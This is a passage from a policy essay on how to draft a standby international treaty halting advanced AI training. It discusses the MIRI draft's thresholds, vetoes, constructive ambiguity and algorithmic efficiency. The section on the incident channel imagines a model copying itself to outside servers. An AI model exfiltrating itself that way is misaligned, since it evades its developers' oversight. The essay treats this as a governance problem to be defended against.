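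Rigid rules are more attractive when uncertainty is small, which was also a prediction of the rational design project. Leaving a policy to governments' discretion is safer when it is a poor substitute for the policy the treaty regulates. For example, a government that has promised low tariffs can safely be left to set its own subsidies if subsidies are an inefficient way to gain at its partners' expense. The same test applies to an AI halt. Leaving states free to run existing models, as the MIRI draft mostly does, is safe only while doing so is a poor substitute for training new ones.

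*International agreements on product standard* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2003) considers how governments can agree on standards when some products don't exist yet. Under fairly weak conditions, the best agreement in their model combines specific standards for existing products, a rigid rule against discrimination, and arbitration for cases the text doesn't cover. Nondiscrimination is the only rigid rule for all products that improves the agreement whatever the future products turn out to be. A halt agreement could similarly list known training methods, require every limit to apply equally to all parties' developers, and set up a body to classify new methods. The equality rule would make it harder for a government to propose a definition that restricted only its rival, but it wouldn't help anyone judge whether a new method was dangerous.

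How much freedom this body should have depends on how well informed it is. Maggi describes a model, built with Staiger, of how active a trade court should be. If the court is well informed, governments should deliberately leave gaps for it to fill. If it is moderately informed, they should write vague terms and let it interpret them. If it is poorly informed, they should bar it from doing either. Governments also bring more disputes to a less accurate court, because they hope it will err in their favor.

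A technical body for a halt would know little when the treaty enters into force, but much more after some years of receiving the reports that the MIRI draft requires, which include all the code and data for each larger training run. Negotiators could therefore expand its powers on a schedule, so that it at first only proposes changes to the threshold and later makes them. Maggi and Staiger also found that a court should never be able to set aside an obligation that the text states clearly. The MIRI draft lets an official replace a number in the text. This resembles the power they advise against, but differs because the treaty openly grants it, which makes the number provisional from the start. Drafters should still say clearly in the definition of the threshold that the number can change.

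### A treaty that lasted and a base that closed

*Contracting States* (Cooley and Spruyt, 2009) uses incomplete contracts to explain why some arrangements for sharing sovereign powers last while others collapse. Spruyt sets out the theory in a keynote address, *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America* (2009). Whoever holds the residual rights, meaning the rights to decide what the agreement leaves open, has leverage whenever the parties renegotiate, and this can matter more than military strength. An incomplete agreement lasts if institutions secure the joint gains or if the parties have nobody else to deal with. It tends to unravel when the holder of the residual rights finds another partner.

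The Treaty of Rome of 1957, which created the European Economic Community, is Spruyt's main example of an agreement that lasted. It left much unspecified, partly because this let governments avoid decisions that would have provoked opposition at home. A year later one observer thought a major recession might turn it into almost a dead letter. Instead the Community grew into the European Union. The members were roughly equal in power, all of them stood to gain from integration, and they gave a commission and a court above them much of the authority to fill the gaps. Spruyt argues that weaker states are reluctant to sign an incomplete agreement unless the stronger ones limit their own power in this way. The court then went further than governments had expected by ruling that Community law overrode national law, although they had never clearly agreed to this.

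The arrangement for the American military base in Uzbekistan is an example of a collapse. The United States was by far the stronger party, but Uzbekistan held the residual rights over the site. Russia then signalled that it would offer a security relationship with less interference in Uzbek domestic affairs. This gave Uzbekistan an alternative, and it expelled the Americans in July 2005.

Two cases picked to illustrate a theory can't establish it, and Spruyt treats the motives of states as given. But the comparison does identify a danger for a halt, because a state that wants to leave can resume training without finding another partner. The European case shows that a third party can hold residual rights for decades, although the founding members expected the court to play a minor part and were not giving up a potentially decisive advantage. Washington and Beijing know how such bodies can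 grow and would probably be more careful about what they handed over.

### The thirty-day rule

If inaction would pose a security risk, Article III of the MIRI draft lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that states must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and any Council member can veto that approval.

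Suppose a new algorithm halves the compute needed for a dangerous system, and the Director-General halves the threshold the same day. If either the United States or China withholds approval, the old threshold returns on day thirty-one. The Director-General can therefore change the threshold alone for only a month, and each Council member holds the residual right to restore the old one by withholding approval.

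A member can also trade its veto for concessions. A government that could accept the lower threshold might still withhold approval until the other side relaxed an export control, and it would only have to wait for the deadline. But the veto also lets a cautious government block a looser limit, for example if the Director-General decided that the threshold could safely double.

The rule itself has gaps. Another paragraph gives each member a veto over any decision of the technical body, and Scher and colleagues write in their notes that its rapid decisions must survive that veto. A member could perhaps cancel an emergency change on the first day, which would make the thirty-day period nearly useless. The text also does not forbid the Director-General from making the same change again on day thirty-one, which would make the Council's approval meaningless. The Council can recall the Director-General,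 but presumably only by consensus, so one member could protect a Director-General the other wanted to remove.

For large training runs, a veto in the Council would do less harm than it seems. Under Article IV, no run above a second, lower threshold can start without written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If China vetoed a stricter ban, American inspectors could still refuse each run that the ban would have covered. But runs below the lower threshold need no approval. If a new algorithm made runs of that size dangerous and one member refused to lower the threshold, the other couldn't block them under Article IV. Negotiators who can protect only one emergency power from the veto should therefore choose the power to lower this second threshold.

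### Other defaults

The table shows what happens to an emergency change after thirty days if the Council can't agree, under the thirty-day rule and some alternatives.

| Default after thirty days | What restores the old number | Who gains leverage |
|---|---|---|
| The change lapses unless all members approve (MIRI draft) | One member withholding approval | A member that prefers the old number |
| The change stands unless a member objects | One member objecting openly | The same member, but it must act and explain itself |
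| The change stands unless all members reject it | All members acting together | The Director-General and any member that prefers the new number |
| A stricter number, fixed in advance, takes over | All members acting together | The member that minds a strict limit least |

Letting a change to the threshold stand unless all members reject it would remove the single veto. But if this rule covered increases, the Director-General and one government could raise the threshold against the other government's wishes, and neither government would sign a treaty that allowed this. A more plausible rule would let a reduction stand unless all members rejected it, while an increase would lapse unless all approved it. Each government could still block a looser limit but could no longer block a tighter one alone.

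This version also has a drawback, because overly strict limits would accumulate and a government with little interest in AI could demand concessions for agreeing to correct them. A treaty could contain the problem by restricting how far the Director-General may lower the threshold in one step, or by having every emergency change expire after a year. No default eliminates hold-up, so negotiators have to choose which kind they would rather risk. If they fear a missed danger more than an unnecessary restriction, they should give the leverage to the side that wants the lower threshold.

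Control could also shift with circumstances. Hart describes research by Kaplan and Strömberg on contracts between start-ups and their investors, which often make voting control depend on measurable results. The investor might take over the board if earnings fall below a set level, and the founder regains control as the firm does better. A standby treaty could leave the veto intact in ordinary times and suspend it for a fixed period after activation, whoever has the authority to declare activation. Governments would then give up the veto only when it does the most harm. But states may not agree that this situation has arisen, because they may have no equivalent of the accounts an investor can check.

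### An example with invented numbers

A treaty could fix the compute threshold now, leave it open, or let a delegate choose it later. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a crisis comes and the parties lose 100 units if the threshold is wrong at that point. A number fixed today has a 40 percent chance of being wrong by then. If the treaty leaves the number open, the parties need five months to agree on one and lose 5 units each month, with a 50 percent chance that one of them extracts concessions worth 40 units from the others. A delegate takes 10 units to set up and has a 15 percent chance of choosing the wrong number.

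| Treatment | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the number now | 0.40 × 100 | 40 |
| Leave it open | 5 × 5 + 0.50 × 40 | 45 |
| Delegate it | 10 + 0.15 × 100 | 25 |

Delegation is clearly the best choice when the delegated number has a 15 percent chance of being wrong. If that chance rises to 40 percent and nothing else changes, delegation carries a loss of 50 and becomes the worst choice.

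A veto could remove the benefit of delegation. If some member always restores the old number, the parties have the same 40 percent chance of a wrong threshold as if they had fixed it at the start, and they have also paid for the delegate. If a member does so only some of the time, the risk falls between 40 percent and what it would be without vetoes. With these numbers, and if vetoes are no more likely when the delegate is right than when it is wrong, delegation beats a fixed number as long as the chance of a veto is below 60 percent.

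The crisis that a standby treaty prepares for may never come. The parties pay for the delegate whether or not it does, but they suffer the other losses only if it does. If the chance of a crisis is 30 percent, the average loss is 12 with a fixed number and 14.5 with delegation, so fixing the number is slightly better. Delegation is better if the chance exceeds 40 percent.

The example treats the parties as a single group with the same losses, although they are not one group and their losses differ, and its result depends heavily on the invented figures. If a wrong threshold could lead to a catastrophe, the set-up cost would hardly matter, and the parties should choose the method most likely to produce a safe threshold in time.

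### Who holds the chips?

All these rights exist on paper, but Hart and Moore define ownership more concretely, as the ability to exclude others from an asset. Under Article V of the MIRI draft, each state keeps its chips on its own territory, in declared facilities that inspectors can reach, perhaps within twelve hours of landing at an international airport. The host government can still lock inspectors out, and they can't keep it away from its chips, so in Hart and Moore's sense the host owns the chips whatever the Council decides.

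The United States and China could therefore each block a halt by using their formal veto on the Council or by refusing to stop. Other countries with large clusters would have no seat on the Council at first, but they could also refuse to stop. Removing the formal veto would not change any country's ability to refuse.

Physical control of a data centre has limits, however. Hart remarks that buying a mine is not worth much if its manager is indispensable, and a government that takes over a data centre still needs engineers willing to work there. It also needs foreign suppliers to replace its chips, although losing them would take effect too slowly to stop a run lasting weeks or months. Rival states may also be able to disable the site, which is partly why the MIRI draft concentrates chips in few places. A government that expects to lose a data centre has less to gain from seizing it.

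The written rules affect how quickly a government that has lost a vote can train anyway, because it must first refuse access or expel the inspectors, which alerts the other governments. They have time to respond if a decisive training run would take months, but if it would take days, physical control of the hardware almost certainly matters more than any right the treaty grants.

Negotiators could also try to change who can exclude whom from using AI chips. Suppose chips in declared facilities ran only with a digital permit that both governments had to renew every few weeks. If either refused, the chips would stop, so the physical default would be a halt. The permit system would have to withstand tampering by a host government that possessed the hardware and had strong reasons to break the system. It would also let each government hold up the other's ordinary commercial computing. Governments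 would probably accept such a lock only for the largest clusters, or only if it began operating at activation.

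## When does deliberately vague wording help, and when does it fail?

Negotiators who cannot agree on a term can leave a gap, appoint someone to fill it, or choose words that each side can read in its own way. Diplomats call the last option constructive ambiguity, a phrase usually credited to Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state in the mid-1970s.

Suppose Washington wants a halt to cover fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and Beijing doesn't. The treaty could be silent on fine-tuning or delegate the decision to the technical body. It could also use constructive ambiguity by banning "significant training", with each delegation choosing the word "significant" knowing that it could tell its own government it had won. A drafter who writes "training" without noticing the disagreement is just careless. Parties can usually correct a careless clause once someone points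 it out, as they could with the conflicting deadlines for consolidating chips in the MIRI draft. A deliberately vague clause is harder to correct because the parties chose it to avoid settling their disagreement.

Deliberately vague wording lets each government sign the treaty under its own reading, defend that reading at home and begin to benefit from the rest of the agreement. The governments are betting that their disagreement will soften with time, or that the situation in which their readings differ will never arise. If it does arise, they may have publicly defended opposite readings for years, which makes compromise harder than it was at the start. Vague wording is tempting in a standby halt because many of the clauses matter only after activation, which may never come. But those clauses are the reason for having the treaty, and they would first be tested in a crisis.

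### How lawyers choose between readings

The standard rules for interpreting treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith and gives its words their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that shows they agree on it, and other relevant rules of international law. A word has a special meaning if the parties intended one.

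Article 32 allows the interpreter to use the negotiating record and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty to confirm a meaning, or to settle it if the first method leaves it unclear or produces an absurd result. Article 33 covers treaties in several languages. Each official version counts equally unless the parties have agreed otherwise, and the interpreter presumes that the terms mean the same in all of them. If the other rules don't resolve a difference between versions, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose.

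These rules work poorly on a phrase like "significant training". It has no precise ordinary meaning, the purpose of a halt would favour a broad reading, and the negotiating record would show that two delegations wanted opposite things. A court would have to choose a reading even though the parties never had a common intention, and one government would be bound to something it believed it had refused. In practice, no court could impose a reading on Washington or Beijing without their consent, so each would apply the rules for itself. China is a party to the Convention, and the United States, which never ratified it, accepts most of these rules as customary law. They could therefore agree on how to interpret the phrase and still disagree about what it means.

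Two of the best-known cases of constructive ambiguity are UN Security Council resolutions, which are not treaties. The International Court of Justice said in its 2010 opinion on Kosovo that the Vienna Convention's rules for interpreting treaties offer guidance on resolutions too, but that an interpreter may also need to examine what Council members said when a resolution was adopted.

### Withdrawal from "territories"

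In June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai peninsula, Gaza, the West Bank including East Jerusalem, and the Golan Heights. That November, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, drafted by the British ambassador, Lord Caradon. The resolution links Israeli withdrawal to the right of every state in the area to live within "secure and recognized boundaries". The English text refers to withdrawal from "territories occupied in the recent conflict", without "all" or "the" before "territories".

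Israel concluded that it could keep some of the land and negotiate the border, while the Arab states concluded that Israel had to leave all of it. The Arab states relied on the preamble, which emphasizes "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war", and on the French version, in which *des territoires occupés* most naturally means "from the occupied territories". The omission of "all the" before "territories" was deliberate. A Latin American draft with the phrase "all the territories" had failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed in the General Assembly in July. Before the vote in November, India's representative said he understood the resolution to mean complete withdrawal, while Caradon said that only the resolution itself would bind the members.

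The vague wording of UN Security Council Resolution 242 won a unanimous vote and produced a framework that Egypt, Jordan and Israel all accepted. That agreement lasted until a UN envoy, Gunnar Jarring, needed a single interpretation of the wording. In February 1971, he asked Egypt to commit to peace and Israel to commit to withdrawing to the old Egyptian border. Egypt said it was ready for a peace agreement, with conditions, but Israel replied that it would not return to the lines it held before the June 1967 war. Jarring's mission stalled, and Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel in October 1973.

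Israel eventually left Sinai under a 1979 peace treaty that set out the border and the stages of withdrawal in detail. No comparable agreement followed for the West Bank or the Golan Heights, and governments still disagree about what the resolution requires there. So the vague text helped start talks that produced a precise one, but only where both sides wanted a deal. It probably lasted so long because it had no deadline.

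### Defences that nobody had built

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Its drafters, like anyone defining covered training, had to deal with technologies that did not exist yet. Article II defines an ABM system by its purpose and describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V bans the development, testing and deployment of systems based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers. In the separate Agreed Statement D, the parties promised to discuss specific limits if anyone created systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers.

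In March 1983, Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which aimed to build a missile shield partly based in space. Planned tests of its components raised the question of whether the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed them. In October 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said it did. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the word "currently" limited the treaty's definition of an ABM system to the technologies of 1972. He added that Statement D would have been pointless if Article V already covered later technologies.

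Defenders of the traditional reading, including some of the American negotiators, replied that the word "currently" made the list illustrative. They read Statement D as dealing with new technology at the fixed land sites where the treaty permitted some defences. Both camps searched the secret negotiating record and drew opposite conclusions. The traditional reading fits Article 31 better, because a treaty meant to prevent nationwide missile defences would achieve little if it allowed those defences to use lasers.

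This may not have been constructive ambiguity. American negotiators thought they had settled the point, but a later administration read the text as ambiguous when it needed it to be. Wording that its drafters considered clear can therefore turn out to be vague, especially when it describes a technology that then changes.

Within days, Secretary of State George Shultz said the United States would keep to the traditional reading in practice, although he maintained that the broader one was legally justified. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the record in 1987 and rejected the broader reading, and Congress limited spending to tests that fitted the traditional one. The dispute still did damage at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, where Mikhail Gorbachev insisted on confining tests of space-based components to laboratories, Reagan refused, and they failed to agree on deep cuts in nuclear weapons.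 The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993, and George W. Bush's administration left the treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

The U.S. Congress, which controlled the budget, was the main check on reinterpretation, helped by public debate. Parties to a halt could not count on the same check in China, or in either country if the training was secret.

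### A breach that the Council would "consider"

Resolution 1441 is the closest parallel to the trigger of a standby halt. In November 2002, the Security Council gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to cooperate with weapons inspectors. If inspectors reported a further breach, the Council would meet immediately "to consider the situation". The resolution also recalled the Council's earlier warnings of "serious consequences". The United States wanted to be free to use force without another vote, while France and Russia wanted to require one. The word "consider" made agreement possible because it committed the Council to meet but left open whether it had to reach a decision.

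The governments explained how they read the text on the day of the vote. The American ambassador said that it contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", but that it would not stop any state from acting if the Council did not. France, Russia and China issued a joint statement that also ruled out the automatic use of force and left the next step to the Council. All fifteen members, including Syria, voted in favour. Inspectors were working in Iraq again within three weeks, after an absence of almost four years.

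By March 2003, American and British troops were ready to invade, and their governments were unwilling to wait. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, said his remaining work would take months. The two governments sought a second resolution, then abandoned it on 17 March after France threatened a veto. They argued instead that Iraq's breaches had revived a 1990 authorization to use force. Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, had advised privately on 7 March that there was a reasonable case for this view but that a second resolution was the safest legal course. His public statement ten days later omitted these doubts. The invasion began on 20 March, and no one ever found the stockpiles of banned weapons that the two governments had described.

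The ambiguity lasted just over four months. It left open who could decide that Iraq had used up its last chance, so it failed as soon as somebody wanted to act. Governments split similarly in 2025 over whether UN sanctions on Iran had returned.

In each dispute, the advantage went to the party that could act on its own reading without the others' help. Israel held the land, the United States had the test programme, and the Americans and British had the troops. In a halt, the advantage would go to a government that wanted to keep training, because it controls its own data centres. If the definition of covered training were vague, any government that preferred a loose reading could therefore follow it until the dispute was settled.

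### One dialogue with two names

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping used the same technique for AI when they met in Washington in September 2026. Each government published its own account of their understanding, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House also claimed the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quoted a more guarded response from Beijing.

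| Point | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

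The difference in names causes almost no trouble at present. Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI in general, so officials can hold the same meeting under both titles. The difference would matter in a treaty. The MIRI draft defines "superintelligence" much more narrowly, in a way that would exclude every ordinary product Trump's term includes. If the English text of a halt restricted "super intelligence" and the Chinese text restricted "artificial intelligence", an interpreter would have to presume under Article 33 that both meant the same thing. The treaty could then ban nearly all AI development, or only something that does not exist yet. Negotiators can easily avoid this by including a definition.

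The two governments also differ about what the talks are for. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called them an "important pathway" for global governance of AI and said the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Both positions are compatible with a first meeting, but they would be much harder to reconcile in a treaty with an international inspectorate. Under Article 31, a dispute over the treaty's purpose could also spread to other clauses.

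The incident channel has a more practical problem. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what the governments would tell each other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threatened national security, but the published accounts don't mention that threshold. This silence may simply mean that officials had not finished the work. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds that a model has copied itself to outside servers and deletes the copies within an hour. Each government can decide for itself whether that is an incident, and each will be tempted to count only the other's failures.

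Both accounts included a promise of a further exchange in or by November. On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

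Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

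It is therefore uncertain whether the promised exchange took place. A conversation between the leaders might count as one, but the public accounts from Shenzhen do not describe a separate session of the dialogue. They also do not define an incident or list what the governments must share, so the meeting apparently did not settle either point.

One understanding from Shenzhen is even harder to interpret because it has no agreed wording. Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Spoken agreements can bind states, but the Vienna Convention covers only written ones.

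The channel can still be useful. Officials can call each other without having defined an incident, and they might learn from a few real calls what the definition should be. But the example shows how little a shared announcement can settle, even on a modest measure that both governments say they want.

### Which clauses can stay vague?

Negotiators can reasonably tolerate vagueness in aims and preambles, but not in a clause that somebody must apply within days. The MIRI draft aims to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. Two governments could disagree for years about what "safely" means and still have the same duty to stop the next large training run. Vague aims may also bring in more supporters. Scher and colleagues are mainly worried about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, but they expect some governments to support a halt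 out of fear of mass unemployment or war. A preamble that mentions all these dangers in general terms would let each government sign for its own reasons.

Their restrictions on research are a harder case. Suppose an engineer finds a way to run existing models with half the memory, and an inspector has to decide whether this work would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The engineer's government says the method only makes today's products cheaper, but a rival government says it frees chips for experiments on stronger models.

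The treaty's purpose supports the rival, because Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, a point well short of superintelligence. But the engineer's government could reply that Scher and colleagues also describe the research restrictions as narrowly targeted. The word "materially" does not settle the dispute, because it adds a question of degree to a forecast already in dispute. The engineer could publish the method in an afternoon, well before the end of an argument that could take months.

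A numerical limit is much easier to apply than vague wording. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. A new run of that size would exceed their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever anyone thought of the model. The parties could still argue about the count, but it is something they could measure. The phrase "materially advance toward ASI" could be useful as the standard a technical body follows when it draws up a list of banned methods. Inspectors would then check the list rather than have to predict the course of AI research.

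The rule needs a qualification, because preambles can affect how a treaty's binding terms are interpreted. They form part of the context under Article 31, and the preamble of Resolution 242 gave the Arab states one of their best arguments. If the preamble to a halt agreement praised the benefits of AI and every country's right to develop it, a government could cite those words to argue for a narrow reading of the ban. Drafters can reduce this risk by adding an article that gives specific limits priority over general statements of purpose.

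Defenders of constructive ambiguity argue, with good reason, that the alternative may be no text at all. The General Assembly could not pass a resolution containing "all the territories". The Security Council might not have voted unanimously to send inspectors back to Iraq without the word "consider". A halt agreement with a vague trigger could still produce a register of chips and trained inspectors, which would be useful even if the parties later disagreed over when to activate the halt.

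This reply is persuasive for most clauses but weak for the trigger and the core definition of covered training. A government that prepared for the halt because it thought it had a firm promise could be pressed for further concessions if its rival reads the promise differently. Some governments would then argue about breach while others continued to train. A vague security exception could cause the same trouble. If negotiators can't agree on what activates the halt, it may be more honest to leave the trigger open and say so, since nobody would then rely on a promise that the other side did not think it had made.

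Negotiators could also sign with a phrase left vague, require a joint commission to clarify it within two years, and provide that the stricter reading applies if the commission fails. The ABM Treaty had a commission for such questions, and in 1978 the two sides used it to clarify another vague phrase, "tested in an ABM mode". A government that prefers the looser reading would be hard to persuade, because this default puts it at a disadvantage. It might agree if the stricter reading applied only for the first ninety days after activation, while the parties settled the meaning.

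Before signing, the delegations could test how much they disagree about what a vague phrase means. Each would separately write down how it would apply the phrase to the same twenty hypothetical cases, such as a fine-tuning run or a leaked model, and then they would compare answers. They need new wording if they differ on a case that could plausibly arise in the first week of a halt, but they can probably keep the phrase if they differ only on unlikely cases.

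## Can the training to be halted be defined years in advance?

A numerical limit spares inspectors disputes over wording, but it goes out of date. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a limit that stops dangerous training in 2026 may allow it in 2029. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by restricting research that makes training more efficient. A standby halt would not have this protection before activation, because the research would presumably continue along with the training.

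### What the MIRI draft counts

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. This includes pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from large datasets, fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. They classify as post-training any run after pre-training and any further training of a model that existed before the agreement entered into force.

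| Limit in the MIRI draft | Amount | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans any larger training run |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Bans any larger post-training run |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Requires a report and approval before any larger run |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Requires the owner to keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

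The post-training limit is mainly meant for existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty can't recall downloaded copies, but it can forbid large modifications to them.

The cluster limit and the FLOP limits depend on each other. Article II rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 16 of them run at half that speed, which is realistic for training, they perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The time they need is:

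- 10²² ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or about 15 days, to reach the Monitored Threshold
- 10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 126 million seconds, or about four years, to reach the Strict Threshold

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore reach the reporting level in two weeks but would need years to exceed the ban's limit. Scher and colleagues' figures, including the two years mentioned earlier, are about half as long because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. Their definition counts the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw number of operations, so a developer can't lower the count by switching to a smaller format. Miotti counts 32-bit operations and doesn't explain how to convert other formats.

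The draft's cluster size of 16 is one of its guesses. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is a version of the text that accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence. It describes 16 as twice the limit the book called clearly safe. Scher and colleagues say the number might have to fall to 8.

A standby treaty would need some rules that the draft lacks. The draft has no rule for adding up successive runs, so a developer could train one model in stages of just under 10²² FLOP and argue that it had nothing to report. It also has no rule for runs already under way at activation. If only operations after activation counted, a developer with a nearly finished model could add almost another 10²⁴ FLOP to it. The cut-off date for "existing" models should also be the date of activation, not entry into force, since developers would build many large models between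 the two dates.

### How a fixed number ages

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of T FLOP achieves what would have taken T × gᵗ FLOP at signing. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and g = 3, a run at the limit three years later achieves what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signing. With g = 6, the equivalent is about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

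| Annual gain | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run can match after three years | Limit that would keep capability constant | Years until that limit falls to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 6.6 |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 |
| 6× | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 |
| 10× | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 2.0 |

The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP signed in 2026 could by 2029 permit systems about as capable as some of the largest that existed when it was signed.

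The parties could keep lowering the limit, but a definition based on compute would still work only for a while. In the sixfold case, the limit after three years would have to be 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents could reach in a week. The parties would then have to monitor smaller clusters too, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

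Cheaper hardware, by contrast, creates pressure to raise the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, the same capacity would cost about $230,000 after three years and $135,000 after five. More universities and small firms would then own covered clusters and want a higher limit, even though better algorithms would be a reason to lower it.

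### How fast are algorithms improving?

The best-known estimate is from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. They examined 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95 percent confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, efficiency improves a little under threefold a year, with a range of roughly two to six. Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure in the MIRI draft, but it covers only pre-training and its data end in 2023.

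*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and relates it to training compute, F, by the equation C = k log F + b. The term k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data.

They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since models in one family use the same methods but different amounts of compute. It averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on which family is used. Two families gave yearly gains of four and five times, the third gave 20 times, and the full range ran from no gain to 50 times.

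*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by a MIRI researcher, gives an even higher estimate. It tracks the least compute that any developer had used to reach each of several capability levels between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell by a factor of 16 a year for the median level, and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average. For the following year, the researcher expected a factor of 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

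Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the benchmark paper, objected that the result was due to two inefficient models. He withdrew this objection after the MIRI researcher removed both models and got similar numbers. He still thought the method unreliable, because the estimates for single capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Later models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks. But Shah agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. He forecast that the compute needed to match a leading DeepSeek model of September 2025 would fall about thirteenfold in a year.

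The MIRI post measures catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reproduce a capability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster than the rate at which better algorithms advance the most capable systems, because later developers know the goal is achievable and can train on the output of existing models. If the halt is activated after somebody has built a dangerous system, catch-up is the rate that matters, since the halt would have to prevent others from reproducing that system with less compute. If the halt is activated earlier, the parties need to know how capable a system a developer could build below the limit without a stronger model to imitate.

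*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports this distinction. Over the period it covers, improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. Yet the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Some developers also needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. An equal FLOP limit would therefore favour the country with the most efficient developers, and its rival could reasonably object.

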